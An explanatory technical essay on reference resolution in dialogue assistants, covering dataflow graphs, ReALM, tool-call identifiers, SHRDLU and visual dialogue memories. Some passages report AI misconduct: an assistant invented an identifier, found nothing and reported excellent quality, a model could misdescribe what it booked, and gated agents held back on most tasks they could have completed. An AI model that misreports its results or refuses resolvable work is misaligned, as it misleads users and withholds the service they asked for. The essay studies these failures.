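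Each possible explanation of the booking would also leave a different trace. If the system matched "it" to Lena, `refer` returns Lena's table. If it matched "it" to Rosso and then booked the alternative, `refer` returns Rosso's table, and a failed booking and a second call for Lena follow. If the network ignored the reference, the program contains no `refer` call, just a restaurant that the network filled in directly.

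### Corrections and failed requests

Users also refer back to whole requests. After asking when their planning meeting on Tuesday is, a user might say "Sorry, I meant all-hands." The reply should again be a time on Tuesday, although the correction mentions neither. For this, Bufe and colleagues added a second operator, `revise`. If the user of the booking system says "Sorry, I meant Rosso", the program is:

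```
revise(
  rootLoc=RoleConstraint(output),
  oldLoc=Constraint[Table](),
  new=refer(Constraint[Table](restaurant='Rosso')))
```

The first argument identifies the earlier request, the second identifies the part to replace, and the third supplies the replacement. The software copies the earlier computation and swaps in the new part, so "for four" carries over. The original stays in the graph, where an auditor can compare the two versions.

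Revising the graph doesn't cancel a booking the assistant has already made. In a sample dialogue from the paper, the assistant shows a proposed calendar entry and creates it only after the user approves it.

Rosso's table seats two, so the revised booking would fail. The software records such failures in the graph as exceptions, and the assistant responds with a question. For example, if someone asks about meetings on February 30, the assistant says there's no such date and asks whether they meant another. Ambiguous references can also raise exceptions, as when a user asks for "Susan's email" and two Susans are coming to the meeting. Unlike a rewritten request, which must use one name, the exception records the ambiguity.

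### What the operators add

To train the network, Bufe and colleagues collected SMCalFlow, a set of 41,517 English dialogues with 155,923 user turns. Crowdworkers played the user, and annotators played the assistant by writing a program for each request and choosing a reply from automatically generated candidates. The programs use 338 function and argument names. The median request has 8 words, and its program has 40 function calls.

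For comparison, the researchers replaced every `refer` call, and every `revise` call that simply swaps one part for another, with the piece of program it would return, and trained a second network on the resulting programs. This network had to write out the referent itself, although it could copy from earlier programs. Before scoring, the researchers expanded the first network's programs in the same way, so both networks had to produce the same final program. They counted only exact matches.

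| Test turns | Number | With operators | Without | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21,224 | 66.5% | 60.6% | 5.9 |
| Referring to an earlier turn | 8,965 | 57.4% | 46.5% | 10.9 |
| Revising an earlier turn | 3,315 | 56.5% | 47.4% | 9.1 |

The paper describes the first two gains as error-rate reductions of 5.9% and 10.9%, but these figures are percentage points. As a share of the second network's errors, the reductions are 15% and 20%. The experiment removed both operators together, so it doesn't show how much `refer` contributes alone.

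Even with the operators, the network got more than two in five reference turns wrong by this measure. Exact matching is strict, though. When two other annotators reviewed the test dialogues, they left only 75% of turns unchanged. Of 100 errors the researchers examined, 15 were acceptable alternatives and 3 were mistakes in the reference program.

The operators mattered less on MultiWOZ, an older collection of booking dialogues where systems have to keep track of what the user wants. The network predicted the complete state correctly on 46.7% of turns, with or without the operators, compared with 45.4% for TRADE, a model designed for this task. The network got every turn right in 22.0% of dialogues with the operators and 20.5% without them, compared with 16.8% for TRADE. Bufe and colleagues attribute the small effect to simpler references in MultiWOZ. They had also converted its annotations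 automatically, using `refer` only where the salience rule would find the right value, so the results can't show how often the rule fails.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor with access to the whole system can read the program, test the constraint on every node to list the candidates, and apply the salience rule to see why one of them was chosen. The graph then shows what the software did with that candidate. Outsiders can't repeat the whole audit, because Bufe and colleagues released the data and the network's predictions but not the full salience code, which depends on internal libraries.

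The booking can only be made through the program. The network can write "Rosso" directly into the program instead of calling `refer`, but then anyone reading the program can see the name. It is unlikely to do the same with Lena, because it never reads her name in this conversation. Only the system mentioned her, and the network's input contains the current request and the user's two previous requests with their programs, but not the assistant's replies. The wording of the reply is less certain, because a learned generator produces it from the graph and could in principle describe a correct booking wrongly.

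The reason the network wrote this program remains hidden. It may have taken the constraint on seats from "for four", or it may add such a constraint to every booking. A `refer` call doesn't prove that the network was responding to the word "it", since the network may write that call whenever a request begins with "Book". An auditor can test these possibilities only from outside the network, for example by changing "four" to "two" and checking whether the constraint changes too.

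### The price of a readable program

Annotators have to write the training programs. They need to know the functions and follow detailed guidelines, for instance on whether "for four" should limit the choice of table or only set the number of people. *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design*, a 2022 paper by outside developers, estimates that annotating SMCalFlow took thousands of hours. It also points out that richer programs make the network's task harder.

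The language of programs also limits what the assistant can do. About 7% of the user turns in SMCalFlow fall outside it. In one dialogue, a user plans a trip to LaGuardia Airport and asks "How is the traffic on the way there?" The program is `fenceNavigation()`, which makes the assistant reply that it can't answer questions about transit. The program doesn't record what "there" refers to.

The network also has to detect when a request is out of scope. Of the 100 errors, 22 involved this decision, and in 9 of those the network turned a request that the assistant couldn't handle into an ordinary command. In those 9 cases, an auditor would find a readable program for something the user hadn't asked for.

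### Apple's numbered list

Apple took a narrower approach with its assistant, using a separate component to resolve references. *Intelligent Assistant Language Understanding On Device* (2023) describes one mechanism that links an expression to an entity and another that rewrites the request. In *ReALM* (2024), Moniz, Krishnan and colleagues then trained a language model for the linking step. They used FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder, in sizes from 80 million to 3 billion parameters.

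The model receives the request and a numbered list of entities, such as three pharmacies with their addresses. For "Call the one on Rainbow St", it outputs the number of the pharmacy on that street, or 0 if none fits. The entities can come from the conversation, the screen, or something running in the background, such as an alarm. An answer counts as correct only if it includes all the relevant entities and no others.

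| Percent correct | Conversation | Synthetic requests | Screen | Unfamiliar domain (alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARRS, Apple's earlier resolver | 92.1 | 99.4 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 | 97.0 | 58.7 | 90.1 | 98.4 |
| ReALM, 80 million parameters | 96.7 | 99.5 | 88.9 | 99.3 |
| ReALM, 3 billion parameters | 97.9 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 97.8 |

The comparison gives ReALM an advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of data it was tested on. For "Can you make it brighter?", the expected answer includes both a settings entry and a home device, but GPT-4 chose only the settings entry. The conversation scores are also weak evidence of how the models would handle a request like "Book it for four", because the annotators were told to refer to one entity unambiguously.

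Moniz and colleagues argue that a separate component is easier to interpret and replace. The number does record the model's choice clearly, and the list shows every candidate the model had. But the model outputs no constraint and follows no written rule, so the reason for choosing Lena over Rosso is hidden again. If an earlier component leaves Lena off the list, the model can't choose her.

### Tool calls as reference records

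Many current assistants use general language models that can call tools (functions for searching, booking or sending messages). For "Book it for four", the model might write `book_table(restaurant_id="r_207", people=4)`. If r_207 is the database entry for the restaurant Lena, this call is an explicit record of what "it" refers to. The booking tool receives only this call, so replacing the identifier with Rosso's moves the booking there.

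The call resembles the programs that Bufe and colleagues used for comparison, since the model resolves the reference internally and writes down only the result. It contains no `refer` call with a constraint, and so no rule to rerun. The model also has access to the whole conversation when it writes its reply, so it could tell the user that it booked Rosso when it had booked Lena.

An identifier can look right to a person and still be wrong. In an example from *From State to Action* (2026), a user chooses a museum from a list of search results. Two versions of a small model pick the right museum and tool but pass "museum_001", a local identifier, when the tool needs the museum's Wikidata number. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar mistake by GPT-5.1, which gave a tool the customer's booking reference instead of the internal reservation number. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got this case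 right.

Models also invent identifiers. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant running on Qwen3-32B that had to look up faults at "the bonding station". It searched for "BOND-1", which didn't exist, found no records, and reported excellent quality. The paper also found that 43% of the identifiers were invented in 72 calls to tools that accepted any text as an identifier. A `refer` call is safer in this respect because it has to return something from the graph or search for it.

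### How often do calls carry the wrong entity?

In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when several people have that name. The models always chose the right tool, but with four methods that required them to act, they applied it to the wrong entity in 24% to 26% of runs.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Almost all attempts failed when the right calendar event depended on its date or version, but four of the eight categories, including tasks with similar documents or customer accounts, had no errors. About a third of the errors with the most direct method came from requests whose answer couldn't be determined, and the models weren't allowed to ask for clarification.

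The researchers also tried a gate that lets a call through only if the best candidate is good enough and clearly ahead of the next. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two best candidates, the conditions are

$$s_1>\tau \quad\text{and}\quad s_1-s_2>\delta,$$

where $\tau$ is the minimum score and $\delta$ the minimum lead. With a minimum score of 0.5 and a minimum lead of 0.2, Rosso at 0.55 and Lena at 0.40 would lead to a question. In the experiment, the researchers put the rule into the models' instructions instead of calculating scores. It eliminated wrong-entity actions, but the share of completed tasks fell from 74% to 32%. The models held back in 68% of runs, although only about 8% involved a request that nobody could have resolved.

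Longer tasks give a model more chances to lose track of a referent. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, the user identifies one of four meetings called "Weekly Sync" and from then on says only "it" or "that meeting". Across 200 such tasks, eight models switched to another entity in 18% of the cases that had started correctly. In tasks with at least three scored actions, the error rate rose from 3% on the first two actions to 28% on the third.

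Locking in the first choice prevented these switches. But when the researchers planted a wrong entity at the start, the lock raised the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746. Having a second model check the original request at each step lowered the number to 189. A dataflow graph could also carry an early mistake forward, since later `refer` calls can reuse the wrong node, but an auditor could trace the error to its source.

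The tests by Suresh Babu and Indukuri use invented data and deliberately confusing cases, so they don't show how often deployed assistants err. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results for newer models. In single-action tasks where the model had gathered all the required information, Claude Opus 5 always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least 95% of the time. Success required the right tool, target and details, so in these cases the models can rarely have acted on the wrong entity.

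In the same tasks, however, the models often acted before the required checks were complete. This happened in between 37% and 67% of the runs that included an action, depending on the model and the software running it. The action might still be correct, as when an assistant refunds the right charge after checking a different one for the same amount. A call with the right identifier therefore doesn't show that the model had established which entity was right. To check this, Lin and colleagues keep a separate ledger that links each fact to the entity it describes and the tool result it came from.

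A designer could give the booking system part of what `refer` provides by splitting the call in two. The model would first search the restaurants already offered, using explicit criteria such as a table for at least four, and the booking tool would accept only an identifier from the results. An auditor could then read the criteria, the candidates and the choice. If both restaurants met the criteria, the choice between them would still happen inside the model, unless the designer added a salience rule or had the system ask the user.

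## Visual dialogue systems with a written memory of the conversation

A booking system could rank referents by rule and ask the user about doubtful cases, as the blocks program SHRDLU did in about 1970. A person typed commands and questions on a teletype, and a simulated robot arm moved toy blocks and pyramids on a screen. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes how the program combined grammar with a detailed model of the simulated scene to work out what a sentence meant.

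### SHRDLU states its choice or asks

In a sample dialogue, the user told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding "and put it into the box". "It" could refer to either block. SHRDLU replied that it assumed "it" meant the taller block, then confirmed the command. A user could spot a wrong choice just by reading the reply.

According to the survey chapter *Traditional Approaches to Anaphora*, SHRDLU rated every possible referent in the preceding text and picked the most plausible one, rather than the first suitable one. If no candidate clearly stood out, it asked the user to choose among the leading candidates.

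Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) lists much the same cues as Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, including recency, grammatical role and whether the candidate is the right kind of thing for the verb. SHRDLU also checked whether users could answer their own question from what they had already said. If someone has just said that the blue pyramid is theirs and then asks "Do I own it?", "it" is probably something else.

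SHRDLU also had some cruder rules that didn't use the ranking. When "it" occurred twice in one sentence or in two adjacent ones, SHRDLU assumed that both referred to the same thing. The survey chapter gives a counterexample in which someone puts a box on a table: "Because it wasn't level, it slid off." The first "it" refers to the table and the second to the box.

Winograd called such rules only a rough approximation. Suppose someone mentions dropping a Coke bottle on a table and adds that "it broke". The rules slightly favor the bottle as the meaning of "it". But if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" means the table, because people don't repair Coke bottles. "It" means the bottle if the speaker has just asked for furniture polish. To choose correctly, a program needs information about what people do with tools and polish, and it has to infer why the speaker mentioned the accident.

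Unlike most later systems, SHRDLU also had a database that listed the color, shape, size and position of every object, so it never had to recognize a block in a picture.

### A module named Refer

In visual dialogue, a system answers a series of questions about a picture. After "Is the boat on water?", the user might ask "What color is it?" The system has to work out that "it" is the boat, then find the boat in the picture.

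Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Coreference Resolution in Visual Dialog using Neural Module Networks*, built a visual dialogue system out of small neural networks called modules. Each module is named for its intended job. Find locates an object in the picture, Count counts, and Describe reports a property. For each question, a recurrent encoder-decoder writes a short program that sets which modules run and in what order. It also gives each module its own attention weights over the words of the question. For "What color is it?", the program runs Refer, which attends to "it", and then Describe, which attends to "What color".

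Refer looks up earlier entities in a reference pool. Whenever Find locates something, the system stores in the pool a vector for the words that described it and a map that highlights its place in the picture. The pool also includes entities from the picture's caption and earlier answers, so if the answer to "What is the boy holding?" was "A ball", a later "it" can refer to the ball.

Let $x$ be the vector for the phrase that needs a referent, $x_i$ the stored vector of entity $i$, $a_i$ its map, and $\Delta_i$ the number of questions since that entity first came up. Refer computes

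$$s_i=\mathrm{MLP}([x,\,x_i,\,\Delta_i]),\qquad \tilde{s}=\mathrm{softmax}(s),\qquad a_{\text{out}}=\sum_i \tilde{s}_i\,a_i,$$

where MLP is a small neural network that scores how likely the two phrases are to mean the same entity. The output is the average of the stored maps under the softmax weights.

A person can display the weights and see which entity has the largest, but Refer outputs a mixture of the candidates, like an attention layer, rather than selecting one. If the boat gets 0.6 and a dragon's head gets 0.4, Describe receives a map that highlights both. The lookup is explicit in that it has a fixed place in the program and a visible list of candidates.

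The pool can also show what the system overlooked. In one of the paper's examples, the caption mentions a boat and a dragon's head, but the system stored only the head. When the first question was about the boat, the system located it and added it to the pool.

### Training Refer with an automatic coreference tool

On MNIST Dialog, a set of artificial conversations about grids of handwritten digits, the system answered 99.3% of questions correctly. A similar module network without access to the conversation answered 23.8% correctly. Without the distance $\Delta_i$, the system's accuracy fell to 88.7%. Kottur and colleagues explain that a phrase with several possible referents usually refers to the most recent one.

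VisDial is harder. It contains photographs and free conversation between two people, one of whom asks questions in order to imagine a picture that only the other can see. A system has to rank 100 candidate answers to each question. On this dataset, adding Refer and the conversation history helped by some measures and hurt by others:

| Test | Module network without history | With Refer and history |
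|---|---|---|
| Version 0.9: recorded answer ranked first | 48.24% | 50.24% |
| Version 1.0: recorded answer ranked first | 44.15% | 47.55% |
| Version 1.0: score that credits every acceptable answer (maximum 1) | 0.581 | 0.547 |
| Version 0.9, with a decoder that can write answers: recorded answer ranked first | 45.05% | 43.66% |

When the part of the network that writes the program no longer received the conversation as input, the score fell to 48.56%, and most of the gain in the first row disappeared. The system therefore needs the history to determine when to use Refer, and the lookup alone contributes little.

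Kottur and colleagues suggest that noisy training data may explain the lower score in the last row. The network learns to generate programs from examples, but VisDial has no labels for which phrases refer back to something, so the researchers ran an automatic coreference tool over the text. They put Refer in the example program when the tool linked a phrase to an earlier one, and Find when it didn't. The tool used only the text, not the picture, and wasn't designed for this kind of conversation, so some of the examples taught the network to use Refer in the wrong places.

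These labels showed the network only when to use Refer. Nothing in the training specified which entity Refer should retrieve, so it had to learn this from whether the final answer was right.

### Does a module do what its name says?

Kottur and colleagues acknowledge that they named the modules for their intended functions but did not enforce those functions. They trained all the modules together, mainly to get the final answer right, so the modules could divide the work in some other way. For example, Count multiplies every point of the map it receives by a learned weight, so it could learn to produce the right number from a map that doesn't mark each object once. If most boats in the training photographs were white, Describe could answer "white" even when the map from Refer highlights the wrong part of the picture.

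Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Module Networks* (2020), using questions about photographs and passages of text. They compared the modules' intermediate outputs with what the modules' names implied they should produce. The two differed, so the program's structure did not faithfully explain the answer. Training the networks on the intermediate steps as well and changing the design of some modules greatly improved faithfulness, with little loss of accuracy.

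A direct test of Refer would be to put all the weight on a different entity in the pool. If the boat is brown and the dragon's head is green, moving the weight from the boat to the head should change the answer from "brown" to "green". Kottur and colleagues support their claim that the system is interpretable with example dialogues and their maps, not with interventions like this.

### Sixteen operations and a memory

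Verheyen, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic procedural semantics for explainable visual dialogue*, use neural networks only to recognize things in the picture. Their system also turns each question into a program, but it does so with a grammar of explicit rules. The programs combine 16 operations, of which five are neural and ten are symbolic. The other, `filter`, has a version of each kind because it can search either the picture or the memory.

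The neural operations that judge properties and positions rely on 48 small classifiers, each answering a single yes-or-no question, such as whether an object is red or a cube. The researchers trained each classifier on its own question and tested it on pictures it hadn't seen in training. This gives better reason to trust that the classifier named "red" detects red than training only on final answers would. On CLEVR-Dialog, the harder of the two sets of conversations they used, every classifier but one was right more than 99.7% of the time. The exception, for the object "in the middle", scored 97.59%, probably because a row with an even number of objects has no middle one.

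After every question, the system adds an entry to its conversation memory with the turn number, the question, its type, the reply and the current topic. The entry also lists every entity mentioned so far, with the properties that have come up and a pointer to the entity's place in the picture. Like the dataflow graph in the calendar assistant, the memory is a data structure that a person can read. They can look up an entity's state without training a probe, which researchers had to do for BART and T5.

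The topic is the set of objects that the last operation of the previous program received as input. For "Are there any triangles?", the last operation is `exist`, which checks whether a set contains any objects. Its input is the set of triangles, so the triangles become the topic.

### Tracing "What is its colour?"

One of the paper's dialogues is about a picture of simple shapes. After four questions, the memory contains:

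| Turn | Question | Reply | Topic | Change to the entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there any triangles? | Yes | object-1 | Adds object-1, a triangle |
| 2 | How many? | One | object-1 | None |
| 3 | Is there an object to its left? | Yes | object-2 | Adds object-2, with no properties |
| 4 | What is its colour? | Red | object-2 | Adds "red" to object-2 |

"Its" means the triangle in turn 3 and the other object in turn 4. The grammar translates the fourth question into a program of five operations:

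1. `segment-scene` divides the picture into objects and makes a map of each one. A neural network does this.
2. `get-topic` reads the topic from the most recent memory entry, turn 3, and returns object-2.
3. `find-in-scene` follows the pointer from object-2 to its map.
4. `unique` checks that there is only one such object.
5. `query` runs the color classifiers on that object and returns the color with the highest confidence, which is red.

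The second step resolves the pronoun, and the third connects it to the picture. Both are lookups that don't use a neural network. The grammar has other operations for other wordings. A user might ask "Is there a green cube?", then "Are there any objects to its right?", then "and to its left?" The last question is about the cube again, not the objects to its right, so its program uses `get-previous-topic`, which goes back one topic further. For "other objects", the program takes all the objects in the picture and removes the ones in the memory.

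Unlike SHRDLU, the system cannot ask for clarification. If `unique` receives several objects, the system tries each in a separate branch and prefers the one that the earlier steps identified with the most confidence. When a pronoun is ambiguous, the choice can therefore depend on how clearly the classifiers recognized an object, which has nothing to do with what the speaker meant. The trace would at least show that there were several candidates.

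### Accuracy on digits and colored solids

The researchers tested the system on two benchmarks. MNIST Dialog has 50,000 pictures, each a four-by-four grid of digits in various colors and styles, with three dialogues of ten questions per picture. Its creators estimate that 94% of the questions refer back to something. CLEVR-Dialog has 85,000 computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with five dialogues per picture. Each dialogue opens with a caption, followed by ten questions that can refer to anything mentioned earlier.

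| Percent of questions correct | MNIST Dialog | CLEVR-Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Three early encoder-decoders | 45.1 to 49.1 | 55.9 to 63.3 |
| Encoder-decoder with a memory of earlier image maps | 96.4 | Not reported |
| Module network with Refer | 99.3 | 68.0 |
| Neural reasoning network that receives the whole history | Not reported | 98.3 |
| Neuro-symbolic system that first lists all objects | Not reported | 99.7 |
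| Grammar and conversation memory | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| The same, guessing when a program fails | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The network with Refer did almost as well as the new system on the digits but far worse on CLEVR-Dialog. A different neuro-symbolic system, which converts the entire picture into symbols before answering, scored highest on CLEVR-Dialog, and a purely neural network came within a point of the new system. Accuracy is therefore a weak argument for a symbolic memory, and Verheyen and colleagues give more weight to its explainability.

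At 99.0% accuracy per question, a system would answer ten questions in a row correctly in about 90% of dialogues ($0.99^{10}$) if errors were independent. But a mistake stays in the memory and can spoil later answers, so the errors probably cluster in fewer dialogues.

To measure how many errors came from the grammar and the programs, the researchers ran the programs on exact descriptions of the pictures instead of a neural network's perception of them. Accuracy was 100% on MNIST Dialog and 99.99% on CLEVR-Dialog, where the only failures were questions about the middle object when the number of objects was even. Nearly all the errors in the main test must therefore have come from perception.

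### Finding the faulty step

For one picture, the system answered "two" to "How many brown objects are there?", but the right answer was one. The program had three steps: divide the picture into objects, keep the brown ones, and count them. The second step kept two objects, and anyone looking at their maps could see that the leftmost one wasn't brown. If a user then asked for the color of that object, the system would answer "brown", consistent with its earlier mistake, because `filter` and `query` use the same classifiers.

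In the other example, the system answered "three" instead of "two" when asked "How many other objects are there?" It had found all the objects in the picture, removed those in the memory and counted the rest, and each step was right given its input. But the memory contained only one object, although the conversation had mentioned two. The system must have failed to recognize the second object during an earlier turn, so a person would look for the cause in that turn's program.

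Some errors are easier to notice because the program can't finish. If the user asks for the color of "the 6" but the system has misread that digit and has no 6 in its memory, the program fails, and the system can report this instead of giving an answer. Such failures made up 55.0% of the errors on CLEVR-Dialog and 41.7% on MNIST Dialog. The other errors went unnoticed, but they affected only about 0.4% and 0.1% of all questions, respectively.

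After a failure, the version that guesses chooses an answer based on how often each answer to that type of question occurred in the training data. This answer doesn't use the memory, so it doesn't indicate what the pronoun meant. However, the system can detect when it is guessing and mark the answer as unreliable.

### The restaurants as memory entries

Suppose the booking system had a memory like this, with pointers to rows of the database in place of maps of the picture. After the system's reply, the entry might be:

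| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Rosso have a table tonight? |
| Type | Question about existence |
| Reply | Rosso at eight, Lena at seven |
| Topic | table-1 |
| Entities | table-1: Rosso, eight o'clock; table-2: Lena, seven o'clock |

The topic is Rosso's table, because the user asked about it. For "Book it for four", `get-topic` would return table-1. If that table seats only two, the booking would fail, and an engineer would see the failed attempt at Rosso. The system would book Lena only if a designer had added a rule, such as making the last offer the new topic or trying the next table after a failure. With the first rule, the trace would show table-2 in the topic slot, while with the second it would show table-1 there, then the failure and the second attempt.

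A third rule might search the memory for a table with at least four seats. It would find nothing, because the memory contains only what the conversation has mentioned, and nobody has mentioned seats. The program would first have to get the number of seats from the database. Designers have to settle many such details in advance, but an engineer can then identify the one that sent the booking to Lena.

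### What remains opaque, and what happens outside the benchmarks

A person can read the topic slot to see which object "its" refers to. If someone changed the slot from object-2 to object-1, `find-in-scene` would return the triangle and the system would report the triangle's color. Verheyen and colleagues did not run this experiment, but the result follows from how the operations are connected. Unless the system guesses, the conversation can influence the answer only through the program and the memory. However, `query` receives the whole scene along with the object's map, so a classifier might respond partly to neighboring objects.

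Perception remains as opaque as in any neural network. The trace shows that a classifier labeled an object brown but not why. The researchers reply that they have limited the opaque part to recognizing basic categories and that all further reasoning is readable. This is a good answer for colored solids, because a person can check a color at a glance. It would be weaker for a question such as whether a man in a photograph looks annoyed, because people might disagree about the answer and a wrong label would be harder to recognize as the source of an error.

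The paper uses two worked examples to show how to find errors. It doesn't measure how often or how quickly people given a wrong answer could find the faulty step. This should be easy in programs of three to five operations, but it may not be after an hour of conversation, when the memory holds hundreds of entities.

The larger limit is that a question outside the grammar gets no program. Templates generated the questions in both benchmarks, and the researchers extended an existing grammar until it covered them all. The perfect score on exact descriptions therefore doesn't show that the system would understand a user who phrases things differently. A designer could replace the grammar with a neural translator like the calendar assistant's, but training one usually requires questions paired with their correct programs, which MNIST Dialog lacks. The reason for choosing `get-topic` over `get-previous-topic`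 would also be hidden inside a network.

Verheyen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They don't claim that the system's memory holds enough information for everyday conversation, and they say that a better account of how people use context would require further research. For any new subject, someone also has to design suitable operations and find a way to translate questions into programs. They see an advantage in being able to add operations without rebuilding the system, though adding a classifier for a new color might require retraining the existing color classifiers.

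VisDial has natural pictures and natural language, but according to Verheyen and colleagues, earlier studies found that few of its follow-up questions contain difficult references, so a system can do fairly well on it without resolving many pronouns. Artificial benchmarks have the opposite problem. Almost every question in MNIST Dialog refers back to something, but none comes from a person who wanted to know the answer.
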